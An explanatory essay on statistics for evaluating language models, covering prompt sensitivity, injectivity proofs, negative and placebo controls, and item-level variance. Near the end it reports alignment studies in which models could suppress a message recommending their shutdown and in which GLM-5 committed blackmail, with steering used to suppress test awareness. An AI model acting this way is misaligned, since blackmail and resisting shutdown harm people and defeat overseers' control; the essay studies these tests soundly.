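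Adding "please" to the library question therefore changes numbers that are used in all later steps. The result could still stay the same, because changes can cancel out and some steps discard information. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each list to a standard size, so two lists that differ only in scale come out the same. Researchers have often assumed that different prompts can lead to the same internal state.

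### Different prompts have different internal states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a language model gives every prompt its own internal state. The result holds if the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values and training runs for any finite number of steps. Exceptions exist, but the probability that a random start leads to one is zero.

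Suppose, as a toy example, that a model has a single weight w and that two prompts produce the internal states 3w and w². These states are equal only when w² = 3w, so only at w = 0 and w = 3. A value of w drawn from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 3. The proof extends this reasoning to networks with any number of weights.

Write r(s; θ) for the internal state that a model with weights θ gives to prompt s. For two different prompts s and s′, the squared distance between their states is

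h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, which means that it exactly equals a power series around every point. Addition, multiplication, the exponentials in attention, layer normalization and the usual activation functions are all real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or has zeros of measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper takes up no area.

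To show that h is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights at which the two states differ. They switch off the layers if the prompts differ in their last token, so that the internal state depends only on that token and its position. If the difference comes earlier, they make the final position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. The states differ in both cases, so the weights at which the two prompts produce the same state have measure zero.

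The proof shows that the chance of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent, the basic training method, replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the model's error on the training data and η is the step size. Such a step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set without volume. The number of possible prompts is finite because vocabulary and prompt length are both limited, so the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

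Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all are real-analytic. However, their list includes mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The output can jump when the choice of subnetworks changes, so these models as a whole are not real-analytic. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) deals with this in a different proof by fixing the choice of subnetworks, which leaves a smooth network, but an injectivity proof would have to cover every possible choice.

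The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers mostly use a variant called Adam. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to Adam, but not to training that caps large updates or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common.

A more basic gap is that the theorem assumes the weights are real numbers, while computers store each weight with a limited number of digits. Only finitely many settings of the weights are therefore possible, and any finite set has measure zero, so every actual model could in principle be one of the exceptions. The evidence that the result holds for actual models comes from experiments.

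### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code. For each model, they compared the internal states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions, meaning no two states within 0.000001 of each other. The two closest states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For the small model Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs. Again, no two states coincided. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the text from the internal states at all positions. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, so the states still contained the information about the exact wording.

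These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, but they include some of the prompts most likely to collide. One of the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B was two nearly identical pieces of Python code, one with a few extra line breaks at the end. Their final states were still 1.27 apart, even though a programmer would consider the difference in the code meaningless.

### From internal states to probabilities

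Two different internal states could still give the same probabilities for the next token. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, needed to exclude this for another purpose. They wanted to recover a hidden instruction from text that a model had generated under it, which is possible in theory only if no other instruction gives the same distribution of outputs. The model computes its next-token probabilities as

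f(s; θ) = softmax(U · LN(r(s; θ)))

LN is a final layer normalization, the matrix U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. LN and softmax can lose information, because LN discards scale and softmax gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount.

Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the argument with f in place of r. Because f is also real-analytic, they need only one setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different probabilities. They start from the construction for internal states and choose U so that the two prompts have different top-scoring tokens. The part of the argument about training does not change.

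They offer this as a proof sketch, and it relies on all the assumptions of the original theorem, including real-number weights. If it holds, adding "please" to the library question changes the model's probabilities for at least two tokens, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. Those tokens need not be "yes" and "no", and the change could be in the fifteenth decimal place.

### From probabilities to scores

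An evaluator usually reduces each response to something much coarser, such as whether the model refused. Two prompts can then have different distributions and the same score:

| Response | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 30% | 24% |
| "Sorry, no." | 20% | 26% |
| Does what the user asked | 50% | 50% |

The refusal rate is 50% for both prompts. Neither the theorem nor its extension excludes this. In general, the difference in refusal rates is

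Δ = Σ g(y) × [P_B(y) − P_A(y)]

The sum is over every possible response y. P_A(y) and P_B(y) are the probabilities of y under the two prompts, and g(y) is 1 if y is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Δ is exactly zero only if the increases in probability among the refusals cancel the decreases. A real model can refuse in an astronomical number of ways, so exact cancellation would be the kind of coincidence Meehl considered unbelievable.

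The argument from real-analytic functions probably extends to Δ. The probability of a whole response is a product of next-token probabilities. If responses have a maximum length, Δ is a finite sum of such products, so it is also real-analytic in the weights. This means Δ is zero only on a set of measure zero, unless it is zero for every setting of the weights. A single setting at which the model refuses prompt A more often than prompt B rules out that exception, and such a setting almost certainly exists. The same reasoning applies to an average over many items. This extension is an inference that neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues prove. It also assumes that the software samples from the full distribution and that a fixed rule decides what counts as a refusal.

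None of this sets a minimum size for the difference, and some differences are too small for any realistic experiment to detect reliably. If adding "please" moved the share of yes answers from 50% to 50.0001%, a researcher would need about 3.9 trillion draws per wording for 80% power. At the price per draw that Acharyya and colleagues paid, the experiment would cost about $78 million.

A model's score can stay nearly the same even when the text of most of its answers changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. The models always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding), and repeated runs within either format gave identical text. Across the two formats, the small model Qwen2.5-3B produced the same text for only 26.2% of a set of programming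 problems. Yet for 97.6% of the problems, the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed.

Switching from BF16 to FP16 number format changed whether a model answered correctly on 19 of 100 mathematics problems. The model got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16, so its total score rose from 27% to 28%. An evaluator who compared just the totals would have missed most of the changes.

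### Where an exact zero is still credible

The exact-zero null is true if both conditions send the model the same tokens. This is the case in sham interventions, where the researcher changes something that never reaches the model, such as the name of the condition in a log file or a trailing space that the chat software strips out. If many more than 5% of such comparisons are significant at the 5% level, the experiment probably has a fault.

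One possible fault is that the computer ran the two conditions differently. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on the same problems under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With 16-bit numbers (BF16), the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation vanished on the competition and almost vanished on the larger set.

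Companies that host models also process many users' requests together. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), this is a main reason hosted models give varying answers even with settings that should make them deterministic, although specially written software can restore identical outputs. A researcher who runs one condition in the morning and the other in the evening might therefore detect a difference caused by server traffic. She can avoid this by mixing requests from the two conditions in random order.

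Under greedy decoding, changing the prompt can also have exactly zero effect on the answer. According to Du and colleagues, the top token changes only if another token gains on it by more than the top token's lead. Nikolaou and colleagues added a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The internal states were all different, but the predicted next word was always "dog". Long answers are less stable because they contain more tokens that could change, and one changed token often changes the rest of the text.

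Even when the texts differ, an exact tie in total score is quite likely under greedy decoding, because the score is a count over a limited number of items. If 18 items switch between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to switch in either direction, the changes cancel exactly about 19% of the time.

Some random sampling methods have a similar effect. Top-p sampling at 0.8, for example, picks only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. If the probability of "yes" is 85% with one wording and 90% with another, "yes" is the only token kept in both cases, so the model answers yes every time and the difference in scores is exactly zero. Hu and colleagues used this setting in some of their experiments and note that it departs from the assumptions of their proof.

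A score can also be stuck near 0% or 100%. Du and colleagues gave 164 programming problems to TinyLlama, a model too weak to solve many of them. The two number formats led to different text on 68% of the problems, but both programs were wrong in every such case, so the format never changed whether a program passed. With random sampling, a behaviour with a rate near 0% or 100% probably still has slightly different rates under the two prompts. But if both rates are below 0.001%, they differ by less than 0.001 percentage points, which an ordinary experiment cannot distinguish from zero.

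Finally, limited numerical precision can erase a difference inside the model. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that when two prompts differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, their internal states get arbitrarily close as the prompts grow longer, under certain conditions. They asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones and compared its internal states for strings that differed by a single digit. At about 50 digits, the states were already nearly too close for the computer to distinguish. This is compatible with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which guarantees only that the distance is not zero.

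Coarser rounding can make even ordinary prompts collide. Von Strauss found no collisions in a sample of ordinary text when he rounded the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 8 bits, but he found 1,713 colliding pairs when he rounded them to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because a model with rounded weights can still have finely graded internal states, while rounding the states themselves to 4 bits leaves only about 16 levels for each number. Limited precision could therefore plausibly produce exact zeros for long repetitive prompts or very coarse formats, but it is unlikely to do so when a normal question is reworded.

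### What a non-zero difference is worth

Outside these cases, a researcher can assume before running an experiment that the true effect is not exactly zero. Suppose she adds a sentence hinting that the conversation is a test, samples a million responses with and without it, and finds that the model refuses significantly less often with the hint. She has learned the direction of the effect on this item, and she knows that the added sentence caused the difference.

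She can't conclude that the model reacts to being tested, because the sentence also made the prompt longer, introduced new words and moved the request further from the start. With a million draws, a sentence about the weather would probably have produced a significant difference too. A prediction that the refusal rate would change was therefore almost certain to be correct whether or not her theory was true. Even correctly predicting the direction of the change is weak evidence, as it was for Meehl's randomly drawn theories. For stronger evidence, she has to know how much irrelevant sentences usually change the refusal rate and show that the hint changes it more.

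## Measuring how much irrelevant changes move a model

A change to a prompt is irrelevant if a user would say it leaves the meaning the same, like adding "please" to the library question. A researcher can make many irrelevant changes and measure the model's score after each one. The spread of these scores is the model's background variation. She can then compare the effect she cares about with this spread instead of with zero.

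### "RA Fisher" and "R.A. Fisher"

Acharyya and colleagues found that adding two periods to a name can make a large difference to a model's answers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether the statistician "RA Fisher" or "R.A. Fisher" was great, using a separate prompt for each spelling. Over 168,700 draws from each prompt, the model answered yes about 87.0% of the time without the periods and 94.8% of the time with them. The z-score for this difference is about 80, so the p-value is practically zero.

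The control compared the first prompt with itself, using two separate sets of draws. Each comparison was repeated 100 times at several sample sizes. With large samples, the p-values for the two spellings clustered near zero, but those for the identical prompts did not. The test was therefore working properly, and the two prompts do have different rates.

The share of "no" answers fell by more than half, from 13.0% to 5.2%, and about 210 draws per prompt would have been enough to detect the change with 80% power. A rule to ignore differences below five percentage points would not have excluded this one, yet few English speakers would think the dots affect whether Fisher was great. An effect can therefore be large in percentage points and still be irrelevant. Acharyya and colleagues describe such results as statistically significant but not "operationally significant".

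In the paper's text, both prompts end with "Was he great?", but in the caption of the figure that reports the result, the second ends with "Was he a great man?". If the caption is right, the prompts differ in two ways, and the dots may not account for all of the 7.8 points. Some users would not call the change in wording irrelevant, because "a great man" could invite a judgement of Fisher's character as well as his work.

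A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Acharyya and colleagues asked another small model, Gemma 2 2B, to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, using two prompts that differed only in the dots. They compared the answers, 100 per prompt at a time, with a test for differences between whole distributions. The test still rejected the null hypothesis of exactly zero difference far more often than they wanted.

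### A test against a set of equivalent prompts

Acharyya and colleagues replace the exact-zero null with a broader hypothesis, that the new prompt's yes rate lies within the range of rates that equivalent prompts produce. Their test has five steps:

1. The user writes a set of prompts that she considers equivalent to the original.
2. She picks m of them at random, takes r draws from each and calculates each prompt's share of yes answers, p̂ⱼ.
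3. She takes r draws from the new prompt and calculates its share, p̂′.
4. She finds the smallest distance between the new prompt's rate and any of the others, T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.
5. She rejects the hypothesis if T is larger than a threshold, ε.

Suppose five equivalent prompts have yes rates of 88%, 90%, 93%, 95% and 96%, and the threshold is two points. A new prompt with a rate of 91.5% passes because it is 1.5 points from the nearest existing rates. One with a rate of 80% fails because it is eight points from the nearest.

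The number of prompts, m, determines how well the sample covers the range. With too few, a new prompt that belongs in the range may fall into a gap and fail by mistake. If the rates of equivalent prompts are spread evenly between a and b, the chance that a randomly picked one is more than ε away from the new rate is at most 1 − ε/(b − a). The worst case is a new rate at the very edge of the range, where it has neighbours on only one side. All m prompts must be that far away for the test to reject, so

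probability of a false positive ≤ (1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ

An evaluator needs 22 prompts for a range 20 points wide, a threshold of two points and a significance level of 10%. Halving the threshold to one point raises this to 45.

This calculation assumes that she knows every rate exactly. In practice she estimates each one from r draws, and a chance error may put an estimate close to the new prompt's rate and hide a real difference. Adding prompts makes this more likely, so with r fixed, a larger m lowers the power. The estimation error also adds a term of 2m/√r to the bound on false positives and slightly lowers the effective threshold. To double the number of prompts without increasing this term, she needs four times as many draws per prompt, or eight times as many in total.

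A lower threshold lets the test detect smaller departures but requires more prompts and more accurate estimates, so Acharyya and colleagues choose all three numbers together. Their procedure first uses a small part of the budget to roughly estimate the range. It then considers the combinations that keep false positives below the chosen level and searches for the one with the highest guaranteed average power.

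### Statistician, geneticist, eugenicist

The equivalent prompts for the Fisher question varied the form of his name, his title ("Prof.", "Professor" or none), the verb phrase ("was a" or "worked as a") and his profession ("statistician" or "biostatistician"). All ended with "Was he a great man?". Three new prompts, tested next, called R.A. Fisher a statistician, a geneticist and a eugenicist. Fisher worked on genetics and held controversial views on eugenics, so a user might reasonably expect these words to change the answer.

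The test largely stopped rejecting the "statistician" prompt, which differed from the others only in ways the user had declared irrelevant. It had high power for "eugenicist" and less for "geneticist", where it needed a large budget. Results below about 2 million draws are harder to interpret because the bound on false positives is still above the intended 10%, so some of the apparent power may come from the test rejecting too easily.

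In one run with a budget of 5 million draws, the estimated range was 89.8% to 100%, and the procedure selected 26 prompts, 192,307 draws from each and a threshold of 8.5 points. A new prompt then fails only if its yes rate is below about 81%, so the "RA Fisher" prompt from the first experiment, at 87.0%, would pass. Sampling error hardly limits the test, because with this many draws each rate is measured to within about a tenth of a point. The test cannot detect a small change because the equivalent prompts differ so much.

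Part of that estimated spread is probably noise. The preliminary step used 20 prompts with 50 draws each. At a yes rate of 95%, the standard error of each prompt's rate is about three percentage points, so prompts with identical true rates would have seemed to differ by several points. This makes the estimated range too wide and the test more lenient.

The 20 million draws took about 100 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor and cost $200, or roughly 100,000 draws per dollar. At that price, the 2 million draws needed for a valid test cost about $20, and the 420 or so needed to detect the original difference between the spellings cost less than half a cent. Draws were cheap because the model was small and answered in one word. A large model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers costs far more per draw, so a researcher may not be able to afford the test.

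The method has other limits. It handles only yes-or-no answers, and Acharyya and colleagues leave free text for future work. The guarantee on false positives assumes that the rates of equivalent prompts are spread uniformly over their range, which the paper's own histogram contradicts. The test was demonstrated on one small model at a temperature of 1.9. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. If the first experiment used the same temperature and the model chose only between "yes" and "no", the rates of 87.0% and 94.8% would become 97.4% and 99.6% at a temperature of 1. The gap would shrink to about two points, although the ratio between the two shares of "no" answers would grow.

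The user also decides which prompts count as equivalent, and no formula can check that judgement. Someone might object that "Professor" is evidence of achievement and so relevant to whether a man was great. More differences pass the test when the set of equivalent prompts is broader. Because the test uses only the nearest prompt, a single odd prompt in the set with a yes rate of 60% is enough for any new prompt with a rate near 60% to pass. A developer could exploit this to make a model look stable, which is a good reason to fix the set before anyone sees the results.

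### Negative controls in drug safety

Acharyya and colleagues compare their approach to a method from drug-safety research, where large samples cause a similar problem. Researchers look for side effects in the health records of millions of patients. Because doctors don't prescribe drugs at random, these records also have a crud factor, and a drug can be significantly associated with a disease it does not cause.

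To find out how often this happens, researchers use negative controls, comparisons where they are confident that no effect exists. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of ingrown nails in a comparison of two blood thinners, since neither drug should cause them. If the records still show a difference in ingrown nails, something is wrong with the comparison.

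*Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) reproduced three published analyses. One linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury, and the other two linked the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding in the upper gut. The paper then applied each analysis to dozens of drugs that are not believed to cause the outcome. At the 5% level, about 5% of these drugs should have shown a significant association. Instead, 17 of 34 (50%) did in the liver analysis, and 33 of 46 (72%) did in each of the bleeding analyses.

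They used these results to calculate new p-values. For each harmless drug, the estimated effect (the logarithm of an odds ratio or rate ratio) is the sum of a bias and ordinary sampling error. They assume that the biases follow a bell curve and estimate its mean μ and standard deviation σ. A drug with an estimated effect y and a standard error τ then gets the test statistic

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

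The usual test sets both μ and σ to zero. In one of the sertraline analyses, μ was 0.90, so the typical harmless drug seemed to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5. Sertraline itself had an odds ratio of 2.2, with a usual p-value below 0.001 and a calibrated p-value of 0.71. Isoniazid remained significant after calibration, with an odds ratio of 4.0 and a calibrated p-value of 0.01.

The calibrated statistic also behaves differently as the sample grows. A larger sample reduces τ but not σ, because, as Schuemie and colleagues point out, the bias would remain in an infinitely large sample. Suppose the researcher who hinted that the conversation was a test finds that irrelevant sentences shift the refusal rate by zero on average, with a standard deviation of two points, and that the hint raises it from 50% to 53%:

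| Draws per prompt | Usual z | Usual p-value | Calibrated z | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 0.00002 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 | practically 0 | 1.5 | 0.13 |

As the sample grows, the usual z keeps increasing, but the calibrated z cannot exceed 1.5, the three-point shift divided by the two-point background variation.

The mean μ matters for prompts too, because the original wording may be unusual. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent alien creatures and scores how unfamiliar the creatures are. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. If a researcher added a sentence about creativity and the score rose to 6.5, she might credit the sentence, even though every rewording raised the score. Mistral Large 4 was the model most sensitive to rewording in the benchmark,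 and with ten responses per wording, some of the spread is sampling noise.

Calibration requires a reasonable number of negative controls. Suppose the researcher tries 19 irrelevant sentences and the hint produces a larger shift than all of them. If the hint were no different in kind from those sentences, this would happen by luck 1 time in 20. She therefore cannot get a p-value below 0.05 from 19 controls without assuming something about the shape of the distribution, however many draws she takes from each control.

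She also needs the right kind of control. Schuemie and colleagues say that negative controls have to be exposed to the same sorts of bias as the thing under study. In nutrition research, other foods would probably make good controls, but the last digit of a person's postcode would not, because it isn't subject to any bias. Adding a trailing space to a prompt would be just as useless if the software strips it out. A sentence about the weather, with the same length and position as the hint, would be much better.

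The analogy isn't perfect, because the irrelevant sentence really does change the model's answers, whereas a harmless drug does not cause the disease it is associated with in a health database. Calibration also has drawbacks in both fields. Schuemie and colleagues expect it to make researchers miss many more real effects, and they warn that the calculation has to be repeated for every database. A researcher should likewise expect to repeat it for every model.

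### Placebo prompts

Researchers often test a model for bias by changing one detail, such as a patient's gender, and counting how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that any such edit also changes the words and the statistics of the text. They propose comparing its effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase, which serves as a placebo.

Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 919 medical exam questions where gender should make no difference. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone could be misread as evidence of severe gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

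An irrelevant change used as a baseline should alter about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore had another model write paraphrases that changed about the same fraction of tokens as the edit under study. Adding colourful or uncertain language to patients' messages often had a significant effect when compared with adding one fixed, irrelevant sentence, but most of those effects disappeared when compared with paraphrases of matching size.

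They used these paraphrases to re-examine a study of 100 patient descriptions that had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence models' advice. Of 120 tests, five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for colourful language and the smaller of two models. They also compared each edit's effect with the variation between repeated samples from the unchanged prompt, which is close to testing the exact-zero null. The edit's effect exceeded this sampling noise in 14 of 24 cases, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

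With only 100 descriptions, the tests could easily have missed moderate effects. For one question, colourful language changed six percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but the difference was not significant. Paraphrases written by a model can also alter the meaning, which makes the background variation look larger than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a non-significant result as an effect they could not distinguish from that of paraphrasing, and not necessarily as the absence of an effect. Their method does detect strong effects. When they asked whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

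Counting changed answers also ignores direction. Suppose that paraphrasing changes 14 answers in 100, seven towards more treatment and seven towards less, while swapping the patient's gender changes 14 answers, all towards less treatment. The counts are equal, but only the second pattern would be discrimination. Averages, however, can hide changes that cancel out. *Say It Another Way* (2025) notes that paraphrases can change many answers in both directions without changing average accuracy, so a non-significant difference in accuracy does not show that a model is insensitive to wording.

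Yang and colleagues used a regression to account for the direction of each change. They gave two Qwen models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Some swaps turned men into women and others turned women into men, so any general effect of editing the text would largely cancel out. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. But for the larger model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The models were almost always so confident that a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer. A small effect can therefore be clearly distinguished from the effects of irrelevant changes if its direction is consistent, but this does not show whether it is large enough to matter.

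A placebo can also show that an apparent improvement did not come from the change being tested. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tests whether a small model trained only on French does better on English tasks when the prompt begins with a list of French–English word pairs. Scores on three tasks seemed to rise by 5 to 9 percentage points, but part of the gain came from a difference in the answer format. With the format held constant, relevant word pairs raised scores by 2.33 points and random, unrelated ones by 2.60, so the translations themselves had not helped.

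*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a similar comparison in a much larger experiment. The researchers collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting it down. They varied six factors that should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, including a threat to replace it and a conflict between its goals and those of people. They also varied six "non-strategic" factors, including the date, the names of the tags around the model's reasoning and the amount of filler text. The two sets of factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well.

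The non-strategic group included irrelevant changes such as the date, but also explicit instructions not to misbehave and instructions about acting independently. Those instructions were among the most influential factors in the experiment, so it would be wrong to conclude that a threat to replace a model matters no more than the date. Only the date, the tags and the filler come close to measuring background variation, so a fair comparison would set each strategic factor against those three. Järviniemi and colleagues designed the groups to find out how far strategic considerations explain bad behaviour, not to measure background variation.

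### Random changes inside the model

Some experiments change the model's internal state while it runs, rather than the prompt. In steering, a researcher adds to that state a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that is supposed to represent a concept such as honesty. Any large enough vector might disturb the model, so researchers often run a control with a random vector of the same size.

Results from random-vector controls vary. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the intended vector changed how often a model declined to answer, while random vectors had no clear systematic effect, although the control was based on a single run. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random vector lowered the share of outputs in the category of interest by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 points at twice that strength. Relative to the random vector, the intended vector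 raised the share by 23.7 and 33.9 points, respectively. But a single random vector cannot show how much random vectors differ from each other. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and finds that its main results barely depend on which one is the control.

A steering vector with an unrelated meaning may be a stricter control than a random vector. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes an experiment in which a UK AI Security Institute team steered the open model GLM-5 in a scenario where it could commit blackmail. Some vectors were meant to stop the model from recognizing that it was being tested. As a control, the team made a vector from the difference between two sentences about putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. This control changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the vectors meant to suppress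 test awareness. The model typically committed blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf" and never did when steered towards "top shelf".

Smith presents this as a reason to distrust unrelated vectors as a baseline. Although they poorly represent zero effect, they give a good indication of how far the blackmail rate can move for reasons unrelated to test awareness. The team would need many such vectors to estimate that range, and could then check whether the effects of the vectors aimed at test awareness fall outside it.

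## What more draws from the same prompts cannot show

Acharyya and colleagues took 20 million draws, all on one question about one statistician, R.A. Fisher. We can use them to estimate very precisely how often a small model calls Fisher great, but not to tell how it would judge Marie Curie.

Evaluators usually want a conclusion about more than the prompts they tested. Suppose a researcher compares how often a model refuses 20 harmful requests with and without a hint that the conversation is a test. The 20 requests stand in for all the harmful requests users might send, and she can't learn how the hint affects the rest by drawing more responses to the same 20.

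### How variation between items limits precision

The hint probably doesn't affect every request equally. It might raise the refusal rate by 15 points for a request about picking locks and lower it by 3 points for one about fake reviews. Let δᵢ be the true effect on item i. Suppose the items are a random sample from a large population in which the effects have a mean of δ and a standard deviation of τ. The researcher takes r draws from each item in each condition, so her estimate for item i is

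dᵢ = δᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the sampling error. As in the library experiment, its variance is 2σ²/r, where σ² is the variance of a single draw. The items also differ from each other, so dᵢ varies around δ with a total variance of τ² + 2σ²/r. Averaging over m items divides this by m:

Var(d̄) = τ²/m + 2σ²/(m·r)

The second term shrinks as she takes more draws. The first term does not contain r, so more draws do not change it, and only more items will reduce it.

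With 20 items and a τ of 10 percentage points, the standard error after unlimited draws is 10/√20, or 2.24 points. Estimating τ from only 20 items widens the 95% interval from the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side to 2.09, or about 4.7 points.

If she pools all her draws and uses the formula from the library experiment, she leaves out the first term. With refusal rates near 50%, the two analyses compare as follows:

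| Draws per item in each condition | 95% interval, items vary | 95% interval, draws pooled | False positives, draws pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±11.5 points | ±9.8 points | 7% |
| 100 | ±5.7 points | ±3.1 points | 26% |
| 1,000 | ±4.8 points | ±1.0 points | 67% |
| 10,000 | ±4.7 points | ±0.3 points | 89% |
| 100,000 | ±4.7 points | ±0.1 points | 97% |

The last column is the chance of a significant result when the hint has an average effect of zero across all harmful requests. Extra draws make these false positives more common. Even if the average effect over all requests is zero, the average over 20 particular requests almost never is, and with enough draws the pooled test detects the difference. Extra draws did not have this effect in the library experiment because the hypothesis there concerned a single item.

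The number of items also limits power. If the true average effect is 5 points, a correct analysis of 20 items has at most a 56% chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power requires 34 items, even with unlimited draws from each.

She can often improve the experiment by spreading the same number of draws over more items. The total number of draws is N = 2mr, so the second term equals 4σ²/N and does not depend on how she divides the draws among the items. With 20,000 draws in total, the standard error is 2.3 points if she takes 500 per condition on each of 20 items, and 0.8 points if she takes 10 per condition on each of 1,000 items.

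The first term drops out if she wants to know only about the items she tested. For example, a company that opens every conversation with the same question can learn what it needs by sampling that question repeatedly. Repeated draws are also the only way to measure the effect on an individual item. The standard error for one item is about 22 points with 10 draws per condition and about 2 points with 1,000. With only 10, she cannot tell whether a request is unusually sensitive or the result is due to chance.

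### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One psychologist picks some nouns and some verbs at random, gives the same words to many people, and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. Another picks different words and finds that people type the verbs significantly faster. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

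Both psychologists treated the choice of words as a fixed effect, constant across the population they wanted to describe. They should have treated it as a random effect, because another sample of words would have given a different result. Testing more people would have made each of them more confident without resolving the contradiction.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), used simulations to measure the false positive rates of two common tests, one that allows only for variation between people and one that allows only for variation between words. In extreme cases, both produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which would be at least 50% for a test at the 5% level. The pooled analysis of 20 requests exceeds 50% well before 1,000 draws per item. In experiments on models, draws take the place of people, so the extreme cases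 are much easier to reach.

Ball and colleagues looked for the same mistake in claims about what GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, could do. They gave it simple tasks such as counting, sorting and multiplying, with 500 trials per condition and about 37,000 responses in all. In the counting task, GPT-4 had to report how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches. One wording put the question before the list, and the other put it after. They also changed the chance that each entry was a mango from 50% to 70%. These are the percentages of correct answers:

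| List length | Question first, 50% mango | Question last, 50% mango | Question first, 70% mango |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 17.6 |

Every difference from the first column is significant at the 5% level. The last column closely resembles Clark's example. A researcher who used only lists of 10 would conclude that GPT-4 counts less accurately when mangoes are more common, while one who used only lists of 30 would conclude the opposite. Accuracy also depended on the things in the list, falling from 48.2% to 29.6% on lists of 20 when airedales and aspidistras replaced mangoes and peaches.

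The usual margin of error for a score of 89% on 500 trials is about 2.7 points. Ball and colleagues point out that this is only a lower bound. They generated a new random list for every trial, so the margin accounts for variation between lists but not for the wording or the choice of fruit.

The accuracies are long out of date, and two wordings are too few to estimate how much wording matters in general, since they provide almost no information about τ. But the experiment shows that a margin of error based on trials alone can be far too small.

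### 5,000 problems from 100 templates

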